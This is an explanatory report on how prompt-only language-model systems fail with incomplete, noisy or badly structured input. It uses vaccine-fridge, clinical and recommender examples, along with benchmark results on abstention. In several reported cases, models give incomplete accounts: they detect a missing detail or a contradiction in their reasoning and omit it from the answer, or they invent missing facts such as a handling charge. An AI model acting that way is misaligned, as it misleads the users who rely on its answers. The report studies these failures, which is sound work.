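# How prompt-only language model systems fail on incomplete, noisy or poorly structured input

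## How a prompt-only system uses its input, and how failures are measured

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text, called the prompt, and generates more text to follow it. Developers train the model on a very large body of writing, after which it can summarise, classify, advise and answer questions. Organisations now build these models into ordinary software to interpret machine alarms, suggest products or help engineers find the cause of an outage.

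The simplest way to use a language model for a task is to write instructions, paste the current data underneath and use whatever comes back. An application that works this way is a prompt-only system. It relies on the text given to a general model, with no training for the task and no separate code to check the data. *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026), a survey of how such systems store information, calls prompting a "lightweight, training-free interface", which fairly describes its appeal.

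Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, divides a prompt into an instruction that sets the model's general behaviour, a description of the current circumstances, and the task to solve. The context is everything besides the instructions, including records, readings, logs, user history and messages. Weber also points out that a model on its own cannot act. It produces text, and the surrounding software determines what happens next.

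Other designs add to this arrangement. Fine-tuning, as *LLM-based Automated Architecture View Generation* (2026) describes it, retrains the model on data from the task, so the model may learn what a normal record looks like. A retrieval system searches a document collection and puts the passages it finds into the prompt. An agent, as *Memory in the LLM Era* uses the term, has the model choose a series of actions, including calls to outside tools. (Weber uses "agent" more loosely, for any component that takes a prompt and returns a response.) If a sensor reading is missing, an agent with the right tool can query the sensor again, whereas a prompt-only system has only the text in its prompt. Basic retrieval is still close to prompting, because the model takes no part in the search and only writes an answer from the passages it receives.

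Aghaee and Shaker (2026), in *Large Language Models in Sensor-Driven Control Systems*, reviewed 118 publications and concluded that prompt-only systems "can become brittle when context is incomplete, noisy, or poorly structured". They based this judgement on their review and ran no experiment. "Brittle" could mean anything from giving an occasional odd answer to being unfit for use. Determining how serious the problem is requires examining what happens to the data before it reaches the model and having a way to count failures.

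### One request, from sensor to action

In an invented example, a clinic's vaccine refrigerator must stay between 2 and 8 °C, the range given in *Vaccine Storage Units*, guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The refrigerator's temperature logger recorded 4.8 at 10:00, nothing at 11:00 and 41 at 12:00. Someone switched the logger to Fahrenheit shortly before noon, so the last reading is (41 − 32) × 5/9 = 5.0 °C, the middle of the range. A staff member also left a note that reads "fridge fine".

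At noon a program collects the logger's file and the staff notes. It selects the last three hourly entries and the latest note, leaving out the entry about the changed setting. It then writes the record as text that can go into a prompt, a step called serialization. The resulting line contains three times, two bare numbers and a blank. The program inserts that line into a template asking whether the refrigerator stayed between 2 and 8 °C, yes or no. If the model answers "yes", the program files the record, and if it answers "no", the program tells staff to set the vaccine aside.

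Aghaee and Shaker describe much the same path for industrial sensors, where the data are filtered and summarised before they reach the model. They argue that success often depends as much on this preparation as on the model. There may be nobody along the way to notice a problem. Weber observes that automated workflows typically start on a schedule or an event and then run unattended, and people inspect them only at checkpoints the designers have chosen.

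Neither answer that the template allows is right. The refrigerator was in range at 10:00 and at 12:00, but the record does not show what happened in between; the door could have stood open from 10:15 to 11:30. A "yes" hides that gap, and a "no" probably means that the model treated 41 as Celsius. CDC's *Vaccine Storage and Handling* tells providers not to use vaccine stored outside the recommended temperatures unless health authorities or the manufacturer confirm that it is safe and effective, so a wrong "no" holds back good vaccine. A wrong "yes" might leave spoiled vaccine in use.

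### Missing, noisy and badly structured input

The blank at 11:00 makes the context incomplete because the answer depends on the missing fact, and rewording the prompt cannot supply it.

The staff note is noise, meaning wrong, irrelevant or distorted material. It is dangerous because it resembles an answer to the question but gives no time or temperature. If the refrigerator was warm at 11:00, the note may be false. Even if the refrigerator was cold then, the note does not establish the temperature at any particular hour.

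The noon reading of 41 is correct but poorly structured, because the clinic's program dropped its unit while selecting and serializing the data. The unit could also be counted as missing information, and the line between the two categories is blurry. But the unit is still in the logger's settings, whereas nobody has the 11:00 temperature. Adding a unit label therefore fixes the noon reading, while a check before the request can only flag the 11:00 gap. If a faulty Celsius sensor had recorded 41 in a refrigerator at 5 °C, the same value would be noise.

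### Why the failure is often silent

Suppose the clinic had used a few lines of conventional code to compare each reading with 2 and 8. In many programming languages, comparing an empty value with a number raises an error. The program would stop at 11:00, the error message would identify the line, and someone would have to investigate.

A language model has no such stopping point. If part of the prompt is blank, the model still generates a likely continuation from what remains. After one normal reading and a note reading "fine", a reassuring sentence is a likely continuation. The result can be a silent failure, a wrong answer that looks normal and triggers no error message.

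tianpan.co's *The Crash Was Load-Bearing*, an essay by a software practitioner, works through a commercial case. A prompt template includes a customer's service tier, and the system that supplies the tier stops sending it. The model infers a tier from the customer's spending or email domain and is right often enough that complaints do not jump. Testing may not help either, because developers usually built their test cases from older records in which the field was present. The essay offers argument and examples, with no measurements, so it explains how silent failure can arise without establishing how common it is.

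Conventional code does not catch everything either. The clinic's comparison would accept 41 as a number and raise a false alarm, though that mistake is at least visible. According to the essay itself, strict software can also miss a change of meaning, as when a revenue field switches from gross to net under the same name. Conventional code differs most from a language model in how it handles missing and malformed fields.

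### A catalogue of defects, without frequencies

*A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest list of what can go wrong in a prompt. It sorts defects into six dimensions: specification and intent, input and content, structure and formatting, context and memory, performance and efficiency, and maintainability and engineering. Much of the list concerns the developer's instructions, but several entries describe the data.

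Input can lack necessary context, as when a follow-up question arrives without the earlier answer it depends on. Truncation has a similar effect when the material exceeds the length the model can take and an early instruction such as "do not change database schema" drops out. An example of noisy context is an entire log file where a summary of one event would do. Incorrect information is a separate problem, since a model may reason consistently from a false premise to a false answer. Bad organisation includes putting the main question before the background and rules, or opening a block of code and never closing it.

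Tian and colleagues built the list from research papers and from guidelines by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, then refined it in workshops. It does not include counts of how often each defect occurs. They write that measuring how often a prompt fails requires running it on representative models and inputs. They also treat every defect as specific to a particular deployment, since a gap in a prompt that causes one model to fail may not affect another.

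Even a count of defects would not show how much harm they cause. *Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories* (2025), a study of prompts in public software projects, reports spelling errors in 96.7% of the prompts from application repositories. This figure measures how common a surface defect is in text that developers wrote, but not how many answers changed as a result.

### Counting the failures

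An evaluator measures harm by running the system on clean input from cases with known correct answers, then repeating the run after a perturbation, a controlled change such as deleting a reading or adding an irrelevant note. Five measures cover most kinds of failure.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | Accuracy on clean input minus accuracy on degraded input |
| Flip rate | Share of all cases in which the perturbation changes the answer |
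| Abstention rate on unanswerable cases | Share of cases lacking a necessary fact in which the model declines to give a definite answer or asks for the fact |
| Miss rate | Share of real problems for which the system raises no alarm |
| False-alarm rate | Share of normal cases for which the system raises an alarm |

Accuracy drop is the most familiar of these and can mislead badly. Take 100 invented cases:

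| | Right on degraded input | Wrong on degraded input |
|---|---|---|
| Right on clean input | 70 | 10 |
| Wrong on clean input | 10 | 10 |

Accuracy is 80% before and after, so the drop is zero, yet 20 of the 100 answers changed between right and wrong. The flip rate is therefore at least 20%, and higher if any of the ten cases that stayed wrong moved from one wrong answer to another. The drop equals the number of newly wrong answers minus the number of newly right ones, divided by the number of cases. Here the ten newly right answers cancel the ten newly wrong ones in the calculation, but they don't help the people who received the wrong ones.

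Something similar happens with real models. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested eight models on questions preceded by about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of meaningless invented words. They used plain prompting, with exam and factual questions rather than monitoring tasks. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the average accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-5.4 fell by only 2.1 points from 81.2%, but it fell by 26.2 points on the tenth of questions that suffered most. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average accuracy fell by 5.9 points on a set of short factual questions. The main tests switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning or set it to the minimum. A low level of reasoning sharply reduced the instability in gpt-5.4 but did not remove it.

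Some answers change even when the input doesn't, because models usually generate text with some randomness. Zhang and colleagues sampled each clean question 20 times and built sham comparisons from those clean answers alone. They used the change in these comparisons as their estimate of chance and subtracted it, which left the 26.2 points. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) recommends a simpler baseline of ten or more runs on fixed inputs. The variation can be large. *AutoOnboarder* (2026) tested an agent that fills in forms, which is a more elaborate design than a prompt-only system. Across three repeats of its set-up process, the agent submitted 18, 37 and 2 of the same 39 valid cases.

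A system can have a low flip rate and still be wrong, because a question that gets the same wrong answer every time never flips. For example, a system that answers "yes" to every refrigerator record has a flip rate of zero. Flips did become rarer as accuracy rose in *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests.

Abstention needs its own test cases. Rudd and colleagues suggest asking about things that do not exist, such as a software vulnerability with a catalogue number from the year 2037, and counting how often the model replies that it does not know. On this test alone, a system that always declines would get a perfect score. They also advise counting the same reply on questions the model should be able to answer, because an instruction to admit ignorance can make the model refuse even when the prompt contains enough information.

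For monitoring, miss rate and false-alarm rate are more informative than accuracy because real problems are rare. If the temperature is dangerous in ten of 1,000 hours of refrigerator records, a system that always reports "in range" is 99% accurate but misses every problem. Another system that catches all ten with a false-alarm rate of 2% raises about 20 false alarms in the 990 normal hours, so roughly two in three of its alarms are false. The evaluator also has to decide how to count "cannot tell". In a dangerous hour, that answer is not an alarm, but it may still lead someone to check the thermometer.

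All of these figures are imprecise when the test is small. By the standard formula that Rudd and colleagues give, it takes around 246 cases to measure an accuracy of about 80% to within 5 points at 95% confidence. With 100 cases, the margin is nearly 8 points. Miss rates are even harder to measure precisely, because only the real problems count towards them. The 1,000 hours of refrigerator records contain ten real problems, so each one missed raises the miss rate by 10 points.

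## Missing data: when the model answers anyway

The refrigerator record has no reading for 11:00, and a language model can treat that blank in four ways. It can assume a typical value, such as 5 °C. It can ignore the field and answer from the readings it has. It can treat the gap as evidence, for example that a power cut stopped the logger. Or it can abstain and reply that the record does not contain enough information to answer the question.

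All four are sometimes right. Assuming a typical value makes sense when one value is far more likely than the rest and a mistake would do little harm. A travel assistant that takes "Paris" to mean the one in France will almost never be wrong, and the traveller can correct it if it is. Assuming a typical value is a poor choice for a vaccine log, because the clinic keeps the log to catch the rare hour when the temperature is not typical.

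Ignoring a missing field works when the field has little effect on the answer. If a clinic wants a refrigerator's average temperature for a month, one missing hour out of 720 hardly matters. But that hour matters a great deal if the clinic wants to know whether the temperature ever went out of range.

Interpreting a gap requires knowing what caused it. A power cut stops a mains-powered logger and lets the refrigerator warm up, so where power cuts cause the blanks, a blank suggests that the refrigerator warmed up. In a clinic where staff unplug the logger every day at 11:00 to copy its data, a blank at that time means almost nothing.

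A model should abstain when plausible values of the missing fact lead to different answers and a wrong answer would do more harm than a delay. The refrigerator question meets both conditions. But someone then has to find the missing fact, and staff who get "cannot tell" for every trivial gap will soon stop reading the messages.

Prompts seldom include the reason a value is missing or how serious a mistake would be, so the model's training largely determines how it handles the gap.

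### Defaults that hold until the model changes

Users rarely notice a good default, so it helps to know how often a model's defaults are good. The most careful measurement concerns missing instructions, not missing data. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 60 requirements that a developer might plausibly have, 20 for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. The test was strictly prompt-only, and each prompt stated ten of the requirements for its task and left out the other ten. The researchers then used short programs or a second language model to check whether the outputs met each requirement, stated or not.

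Their best-known figure, 41.1%, is the share of cases in which the model met a left-out requirement with at least 98% accuracy. It is not the share of correct answers, and it does not measure whether the model can reconstruct missing facts. Leaving a requirement out lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average and by as much as 93.1%.

The share was highest, at 70.7%, for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary. It fell to 22.9% for requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as warning a traveller about the weather. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers train common formatting preferences into their models. Training can't supply the temperature of one refrigerator at 11:00 on a particular day, so the 41.1% doesn't show how often a model will guess a missing reading correctly.

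Their results on stability are more relevant. When a model's developer released a new version, 5.9% of the left-out requirements lost more than 20% in accuracy, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. One update of OpenAI's gpt-4o made it 48% less likely to "produce skimmable outputs" when the prompt did not ask for them. A system that guesses a customer's missing service tier from spending faces the same risk. Its guesses may be good for months and then get worse after an update the operator didn't choose.

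Writing a rule for every possible gap can also cause failures, because models follow each rule less reliably when a prompt contains many. The models followed a requirement 98.7% of the time when it stood alone, but with 19 requirements in one prompt the average fell to 85.0% for gpt-4o and 79.7% for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Newer models may handle long lists better, but an operator would have to test that.

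### How often models abstain

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of whether models decline questions they cannot answer. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. The unanswerable questions fall into six categories, shown here with invented examples about the refrigerator.

| Category | Why no definite answer is possible | Example |
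|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody knows | On what date will this refrigerator break down? |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | Why did the logger record 12 °C? (It never did.) |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since the model's training | What is the current storage advice for this vaccine? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal views | Is this the nicest refrigerator on the market? |
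| Underspecified context | The material supplied lacks a necessary detail | Was the refrigerator in range at 11:00? |
| Underspecified intent | The question itself is unclear | Is it all right? |

Kirichenko and colleagues had a small language model judge whether each response was an abstention, and its judgments matched those of human annotators on 88% of a sample. They defined abstention broadly, to include asking for clarification, adding a serious caveat or answering only part of the question. Their main score, recall, is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. They also measured the share of abstentions that were warranted, which was generally high.

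Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions from which the researchers had removed all details about the patient. Of these tests, MediQ is the closest to a monitoring record with its readings missing. Model size made almost no difference on average. Llama models with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) abstained about as well as one with 405 billion. In a separate series of models saved at successive stages of training, abstention generally improved from the early stages in most categories but got worse for questions with underspecified context. The researchers suspect that the training data contains few such examples.

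Most surprisingly, two reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before answering, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. Both models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, were otherwise more accurate on reasoning problems. Giving s1.1 more room to reason raised its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed flat or fell. The written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer.

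Two models provide only weak evidence about reasoning training in general, and varying the amount of reasoning in OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. But Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared six more pairs of models and again found that the reasoning versions were worse at abstaining relative to their ability to answer. That makes the direction of the effect fairly credible for open models of up to 70 billion parameters. Neither study tested the large commercial models released in 2026, so the exact rates may not apply to them.

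In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models mathematics problems with a missing or contradictory condition. The prompt told the models to add no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if the problem lacked information. Even so, on the harder of two problem sets, the best model abstained on only 54.2% of the unanswerable problems and the worst on 16.9%. On easier word problems, the same two models abstained on 82.3% and 30.7%.

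In some failures, the model invented the missing information. For a shopping problem, it made up a $9.99 handling charge and used it to calculate a final answer. In others, it kept reasoning without resolving the difficulty until it hit the length limit, and never answered. An operator would notice reasoning that runs to the limit, but an answer based on an invented charge gives no sign that anything went wrong.

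Liu and colleagues then interrupted the models midway and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the endless cases, the model correctly answered "I don't know" at one of these interruptions. A simple classifier using the model's internal activations could also tell answerable from unanswerable problems, in most cases with over 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning. So the models had often detected that information was missing but did not say so in their answers.

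A program that monitored the activations for that signal and intervened during the reasoning raised the best model's abstention rate from 54.2% to 78.2% and the worst model's from 16.9% to 60.9%, while accuracy on answerable problems fell by less than two points. This method requires access to the model's internals, which an operator who only sends prompts to a commercial model doesn't have. Such an operator can still add instructions. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a general instruction describing when to abstain raised abstention without causing many needless refusals. The results of Liu and colleagues indicate how often models can still fail when the prompt offers "I don't know" as an answer.

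### Medical questions with the right answer removed

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) made abstention one of the answer options. They took 500 four-option questions from Indian medical entrance examinations, deleted the correct option from each and inserted "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" at a random position. In this prompt-only design, five models had to choose an option and state their confidence as a number between 0 and 1.

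The researchers called an answer unsafe if it was wrong and had a confidence above 0.8. Both percentages below are shares of all questions.

| Model | Abstained | Mean stated confidence | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 0.863 | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 0.871 | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 0.998 | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 0.691 | 18.6% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 15.6% | 0.970 | 82.8% |

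Every model chose the abstention option less than 40% of the time. GPT-5 chose it half as often as the older GPT-4o but gave far fewer unsafe answers, because it usually assigned lower confidence to its wrong choices. Which of the two is safer depends on the surrounding software. A program that reads only the chosen option would do better with GPT-4o, while one that sends every answer with confidence below 0.8 to a person would catch most of GPT-5's errors. The second program would probably also delay many correct answers, since GPT-5's mean confidence on the unaltered questions was only 0.809.

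The paper gives LLaMA's rate of unsafe answers as 82.8% and its rate of wrong choices as 79.8%, which cannot both be right because unsafe answers are a subset of wrong ones. By the paper's definition, the wrong rate should be 100% minus the 15.6% of abstentions, or 84.4%, which is consistent with the 82.8%. Perhaps some replies were unreadable and one calculation left them out. Either way, nearly all of LLaMA's wrong answers came with high confidence.

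A model's stated confidence is generated text, and it can differ widely from the probabilities the model computes. LLaMA's stated confidence averaged 0.970, but the probability it assigned to its chosen letter averaged 0.280, barely above the 0.25 of an even split among four options. A prompt-only operator who asks a model how sure it is may get a number with little basis in those probabilities.

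The study has a bigger weakness as evidence about missing data. Tahermazandarani and colleagues removed the correct option but left every fact about the patient in place. If a question describes an infection and asks for the best drug, the description still determines the answer after that drug is removed from the list. "Insufficient information" is then not quite true, and a well-informed model might reasonably pick the next-best drug. The experiment measures whether a model will reject a bad set of options, which is useful to know for a template that forces a yes or no, but it is weaker evidence of how a model handles a patient record with a missing test. The near-zero score on MediQ, where the patient's details really were missing, is better evidence of that.

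In a separate experiment, they left the questions intact and added warnings of increasing strength, up to a statement that the information might be insufficient to diagnose with certainty. Accuracy and most of the confidence figures barely changed, with GPT-4o's confidence falling from 0.909 to 0.895. The researchers interpret this as a failure to respond to uncertainty, but the warnings removed no information from the questions, so a model that kept its confidence was arguably right. The strongest warning did reduce unsafe answers, from 18.0% to 13.0% for GPT-4o and from 24.8% to 16.2% for GPT-4o-mini.

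### When the gap is evidence

In a hospital, a value is often missing because someone decided not to measure it. Doctors order a lactate test when they suspect that a patient has sepsis or that too little blood is reaching the tissues. If a patient has spent two days in a coronary care unit without one, that suggests nobody was worried about either problem. Statisticians call this informative missingness.

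Let *Y* be the outcome, *X* the values that staff recorded and *M* the pattern of recorded and missing fields. Missingness is informative if P(*Y* | *X*, *M*) differs from P(*Y* | *X*), meaning that knowing which values are missing changes the probability of the outcome even when all the recorded values are known. *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* (Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi, 2025) shows when missingness is not informative. If a unit skips the lactate test for every patient with normal blood pressure, and the blood pressure is in the record, the missing lactate adds no information and a model can safely ignore it. But if a doctor skips the test because the patient looks well, and the record doesn't mention this, the missing lactate carries information that the recorded values don't.

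Researchers tested whether language models use information about which tests are missing. The models had to estimate the risk of death for 500 emergency patients in a coronary care unit from the first 48 hours of measurements. Logistic regression, a conventional statistical model, predicted better when the researchers added markers for the missing tests, so the gaps in these records did contain information about the risk of death.

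The language models received each record as text in two versions. One omitted unmeasured tests, and the other listed them with entries such as "Lactate: Not measured". Two additional instructions were then tested. One was an open-ended request to analyse why values were missing and whether their absence might be informative. The other was an explicit statement that missing values reflect a clinician's decision that the patient is stable, followed by "Use the absence of measurements as a protective signal."

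The score is log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, averaged over patients. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.693. These are the results for four sizes of Qwen-3, a family of open models, with no example patients in the prompt.

| Parameters | Value left out | "Not measured" | Open-ended instruction | Explicit instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
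| 4 billion | 1.069 | 1.047 | 0.878 | 0.836 |
| 8 billion | 0.618 | 0.633 | 0.609 | 0.507 |
| 14 billion | 0.533 | 0.534 | 0.568 | 0.426 |
| 32 billion | 0.595 | 0.572 | 0.644 | 0.489 |

Writing "Not measured" made almost no difference on average, though it improved the estimates for some patients and worsened them for others. The open-ended instruction to think about the gaps helped the smallest model but hurt the two largest, which tended to raise their risk estimates in response. Only the explicit instruction lowered log-loss at every size. It also lowered log-loss for Google's Gemma and for MedGemma, a version with additional medical training, so medical training did not remove the need to spell out the meaning.

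A simpler explanation may account for part of this gain. If the models generally overestimated risk, any instruction to treat gaps as reassuring would lower the estimates and improve the score, whatever the gaps meant for a particular patient. Kobayashi and colleagues offer some evidence against this explanation. The explicit instruction tended to improve estimates for the same patients whose estimates improved when the logistic regression received markers for the missing tests.

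A prompt-only system can also include example patients with known outcomes, but doing so gave uneven results. With the explicit instruction, 50 examples lowered the smallest model's log-loss from 0.836 to 0.391 but raised the 14-billion-parameter model's from 0.426 to 0.515. The examples made the models overconfident about some patients, particularly those who looked very ill but survived.

The explicit instruction works because a person has supplied the missing knowledge, so it helps only where that knowledge holds. If the connection between the laboratory and the record system fails, a critically ill patient's lactate will also show as "Not measured", and the instruction will lower the estimated risk. Kobayashi and colleagues raise a related case, in which a patient pastes part of a blood test into a chatbot. Which values are missing then depends on what the patient thought worth copying.

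### Training models to abstain

Language models can be trained to abstain better. Tsvilodub and colleagues retrained four small reasoning models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, to stop reasoning once they found that something was missing.

In an online experiment with 83 participants after exclusions, people recognised unanswerable questions well above chance and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. Reasoning models abstained less accurately than the participants and tended to write more on unanswerable questions. The models needed at most about the first quarter of that text to identify the missing information, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that models often detect a problem but proceed anyway.

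The training method generates several responses to the same question, scores each one and adjusts the model towards the responses that beat the group's average. The score is

*r* = 0.5 + 0.5 × *a* − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*)/*n*

where *a* is 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one, *n* is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and *k* is the position of the first sentence noting that information is missing. Suppose a response notes the gap in sentence 10, continues to sentence 40 and then correctly abstains. It scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.625. If it had stopped at sentence 12 and abstained, it would have scored about 0.92.

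After this training, abstention improved by 14.7% on average according to the paper's abstract, while its results section reports a recall gain of 0.175. Reasoning became 44% shorter. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 0.03, so the models had not simply learned to refuse. A cruder reward that penalised all long reasoning reduced accuracy by 0.09.

A third reward, based only on whether the result was correct, also improved abstention but lowered accuracy by 0.02 and left the reasoning nearly as long as before. Much of the gain may therefore come from simply training on unanswerable questions, with the efficiency term mainly shortening the reasoning. The training and test questions were different but came from the same two benchmarks, one of them AbstentionBench, and every prompt warned that information might be missing. It is unclear how well the gain would carry over to a machine log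 or a patient record.

An operator who can only write prompts cannot apply any of this, because it requires changing the model's parameters. The operator can, however, choose a model trained to abstain, and test it by deleting readings from real records and counting how often it still answers.

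## Recommendations from incomplete or noisy user data

A recommender system picks a few items for each person from a large catalogue. Conventional recommenders score every item using past clicks, purchases and ratings. In a prompt-only recommender, the person's data goes into a prompt and a general language model chooses the items. The prompt usually contains the person's history, a list of candidate items and their recorded details, and a request in the person's own words.

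A user's history may include a present bought for someone else, an item's record may lack a detail, and a request may depend on a fact that appears nowhere in the prompt. In an example from *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026), a reader asks for a book with print larger than 12 point, but the catalogue has no field for font size. The recommender picks a book and makes up its font size. A sound reply would tell the reader that the catalogue doesn't record font size. The invented answer is a silent failure, which the reader may discover only when the book arrives.

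### Requests with a faulty premise

RPCBench contains 4,623 such requests, each with one premise that fails. A premise is any condition, assumption or claim that a request depends on. Chen and colleagues started from public data on films, news articles, local businesses, sports products and books. For each case, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview wrote a sound request, then changed it as little as possible to introduce a single fault. The two models reviewed each other's work and the researchers removed duplicates by hand, which reduced the initial 6,250 cases to 4,623.

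The faults fall into four groups and ten types.

| Group | Type of fault | Requests | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | The request omits a deciding detail | 600 | Which weight bench will hold me and my plates? (No weight given.) |
| Underspecified | The history gives no basis for a personal choice | 700 | Choose a book by my preferred format. (No format preference on record.) |
| Inconsistent | The request contradicts itself | 416 | A pocket-sized item that can hold a half-gallon jug |
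| Inconsistent | The request contradicts the user's history | 598 | A regular reader of election news claims never to follow politics |
| Inconsistent | The request contradicts an item's details | 545 | The user names the wrong publisher for a book |
| Inconsistent | The request contradicts recorded opening times | 308 | The user believes that a café is closed on Sundays, but it is open |
| Unsupported | The data has no field for the attribute | 590 | An article that takes under three minutes to read |
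| Unsupported | The answer needs live or outside information | 430 | Which of these is in a two-hour sale at a shop near me? |
| Boundary | The system cannot perform the action | 218 | Put the bicycle light in my basket and schedule delivery |
| Boundary | The purpose is harmful or illegal | 218 | A novel to give me ideas for cutting up live animals |

In a prompt-only test, Chen and colleagues gave 11 general models each request, the user's history and the candidate items. The models had to find the faults without being told to look for them, which makes the test harder than the mathematics problems in the previous section, where the prompt offered "I don't know" as an answer.

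### The composite score

Three language models judged every reply. They first decided whether the reply pointed out any problem with the request, and the share of replies that did so is the detection rate, *D*. For those replies, the judges then gave two marks from 0 to 2. The localization mark measures how accurately the reply identified the cause of the problem. The strategy mark measures how well the reply dealt with it, whether by asking a question, refusing, or recommending something on a stated assumption. Averaging each mark over the detected cases and dividing by 2 gives *L* and *S*, which run from 0 to 1. The composite score is

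*D* × 2*LS*/(*L* + *S*)

The second factor is the harmonic mean of *L* and *S*. It is close to the ordinary average when the two scores are similar and drops towards the lower score when they are far apart. A model with perfect localization but a strategy score of 0.2 has a harmonic mean of 0.33 and an ordinary average of 0.6.

GPT-5.5 had a detection rate of 0.596, a localization score of 0.9172 and a strategy score of 0.8264. The harmonic mean of the localization and strategy scores is about 0.869. Multiplying this by the detection rate gives a composite score of about 0.518.

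Under the formula, GPT-5.5 loses more points by missing faults than by mishandling the ones it finds. With perfect localization and strategy, its score would rise only to 0.596. If it had detected every fault and handled them all as well as the ones it found, its score would be 0.869.

The three judges, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, were also among the 11 models tested. Two graduate students independently checked 500 replies. After settling their differences, they agreed with the judges on 95.2% of detection marks but only 71.4% of strategy marks. The detection figures are therefore the most trustworthy results, and small differences in the composite score mean little.

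### How often the models noticed

On average, the models detected 51.5% of the faults. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 60.0%. Two Llama 3.1 models detected only 19.1% and 22.7%, which pulled the average down. The other nine models ranged from 53.8% to 60.0%, so choosing a different recent model would have made little difference. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus had the highest composite score, 0.526, but six other models scored above 0.50.

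The kind of fault mattered far more. Chen and colleagues report these averages for the four groups, without a breakdown into the ten types.

| Group | Detection rate | Composite score |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | 10.0% | 0.060 |
| Inconsistent | 62.9% | 0.563 |
| Unsupported | 76.8% | 0.617 |
| Boundary | 67.2% | 0.603 |

Excluding the 1,300 underspecified requests raises average detection to about 68%. The font-size request belongs to the unsupported group, which the models handled best. This may be because the model can look for the field that "larger than 12 point" refers to and find it missing, but has nothing specific to look up when a request omits the customer's weight.

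The 10.0% detection rate shows that models rarely mention what they have assumed, not that nine in ten customers would get bad advice. In the weight-bench case, the catalogue lists a 600-pound limit for one bench and no limit for the other. The sound version of the request asks for at least 500 pounds, while the faulty version mentions only the customer's weight and plates. A model that simply recommends the 600-pound bench fails the detection test, though many shop assistants would recommend the same one. The model could pass by also telling the customer to check the combined load against the limit. How much harm the omission does depends on the product, and with a weight bench it could be serious.

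The mix of faults also distorts comparisons between domains. Models detected 57.8% of the faults in requests about local businesses and 39.1% in requests about films. However, 43% of the film requests are underspecified, compared with 24% of the business requests. Applying the average detection rate for each group to these mixtures predicts detection rates of about 53% for businesses and 43% for films, which accounts for roughly half the gap. The film data contains little beyond titles, genres and years, but this sparseness is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

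Sparse records may still lead models to invent facts. On film requests, 20.0% of replies used made-up facts or information from outside the prompt, the highest share of any domain. That figure may overstate invention, because it also counts true facts about films that the model learned in training. Across all domains, the rate was 3.9% for GPT-5.5, 13.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 53.7% for the smaller Llama model.

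### False alarms on sound requests

A model that objected to everything would detect every fault, so Chen and colleagues also tested sound requests. They ran all 11 models on 400 pairs, each made up of a sound request and a faulty version of it with the same data. The models wrongly objected in 24 of the 4,400 replies to sound requests, or 0.55%. They detected the fault in 49.45% of the replies to the faulty versions.

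False alarms were so rare that an operator could make the models much more cautious. Ten times as many would still affect only 5.5% of sound requests. The rate could be higher in a shop, though, because the test's sound requests were unusually clear. The generator's instructions required each one to have a unique answer in the data, while ordinary customers are often vague about things that don't matter.

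Chen and colleagues describe RPCBench as a diagnostic test and do not claim that it represents the requests real users send. If 2% of a shop's requests had a faulty premise, a recommender that missed half of them would mishandle 1% of all requests. An operator can estimate the share of requests with faulty premises by reading a sample of past requests.

### Faults that appear only in the reasoning

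Seven of the models showed their step-by-step reasoning for some or all replies. In 6,625 of 31,172 replies, the reasoning identified a faulty premise but the final answer did not mention it. That was 27% of the cases in which the reasoning had identified the fault, and the share rose to 73% for underspecified requests. The counts imply that the reasoning identified about 41% of the underspecified requests, so the models often detected a missing detail but did not mention it in the answer.

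One of these replies came from Qwen3.5-Plus. A customer wanted a water bottle that was compact enough for minimalist backpacking but also held a full gallon. The candidates were one rigid gallon bottle and three products for disc golf. The model wrote in its reasoning that a gallon of water weighs more than eight pounds and that a container that size could not be compact. It then wrote, "I must recommend Item 1 or nothing," and chose the bottle. In its final answer, it cited the bottle's low empty weight as an advantage but did not tell the customer that the two requirements conflict.

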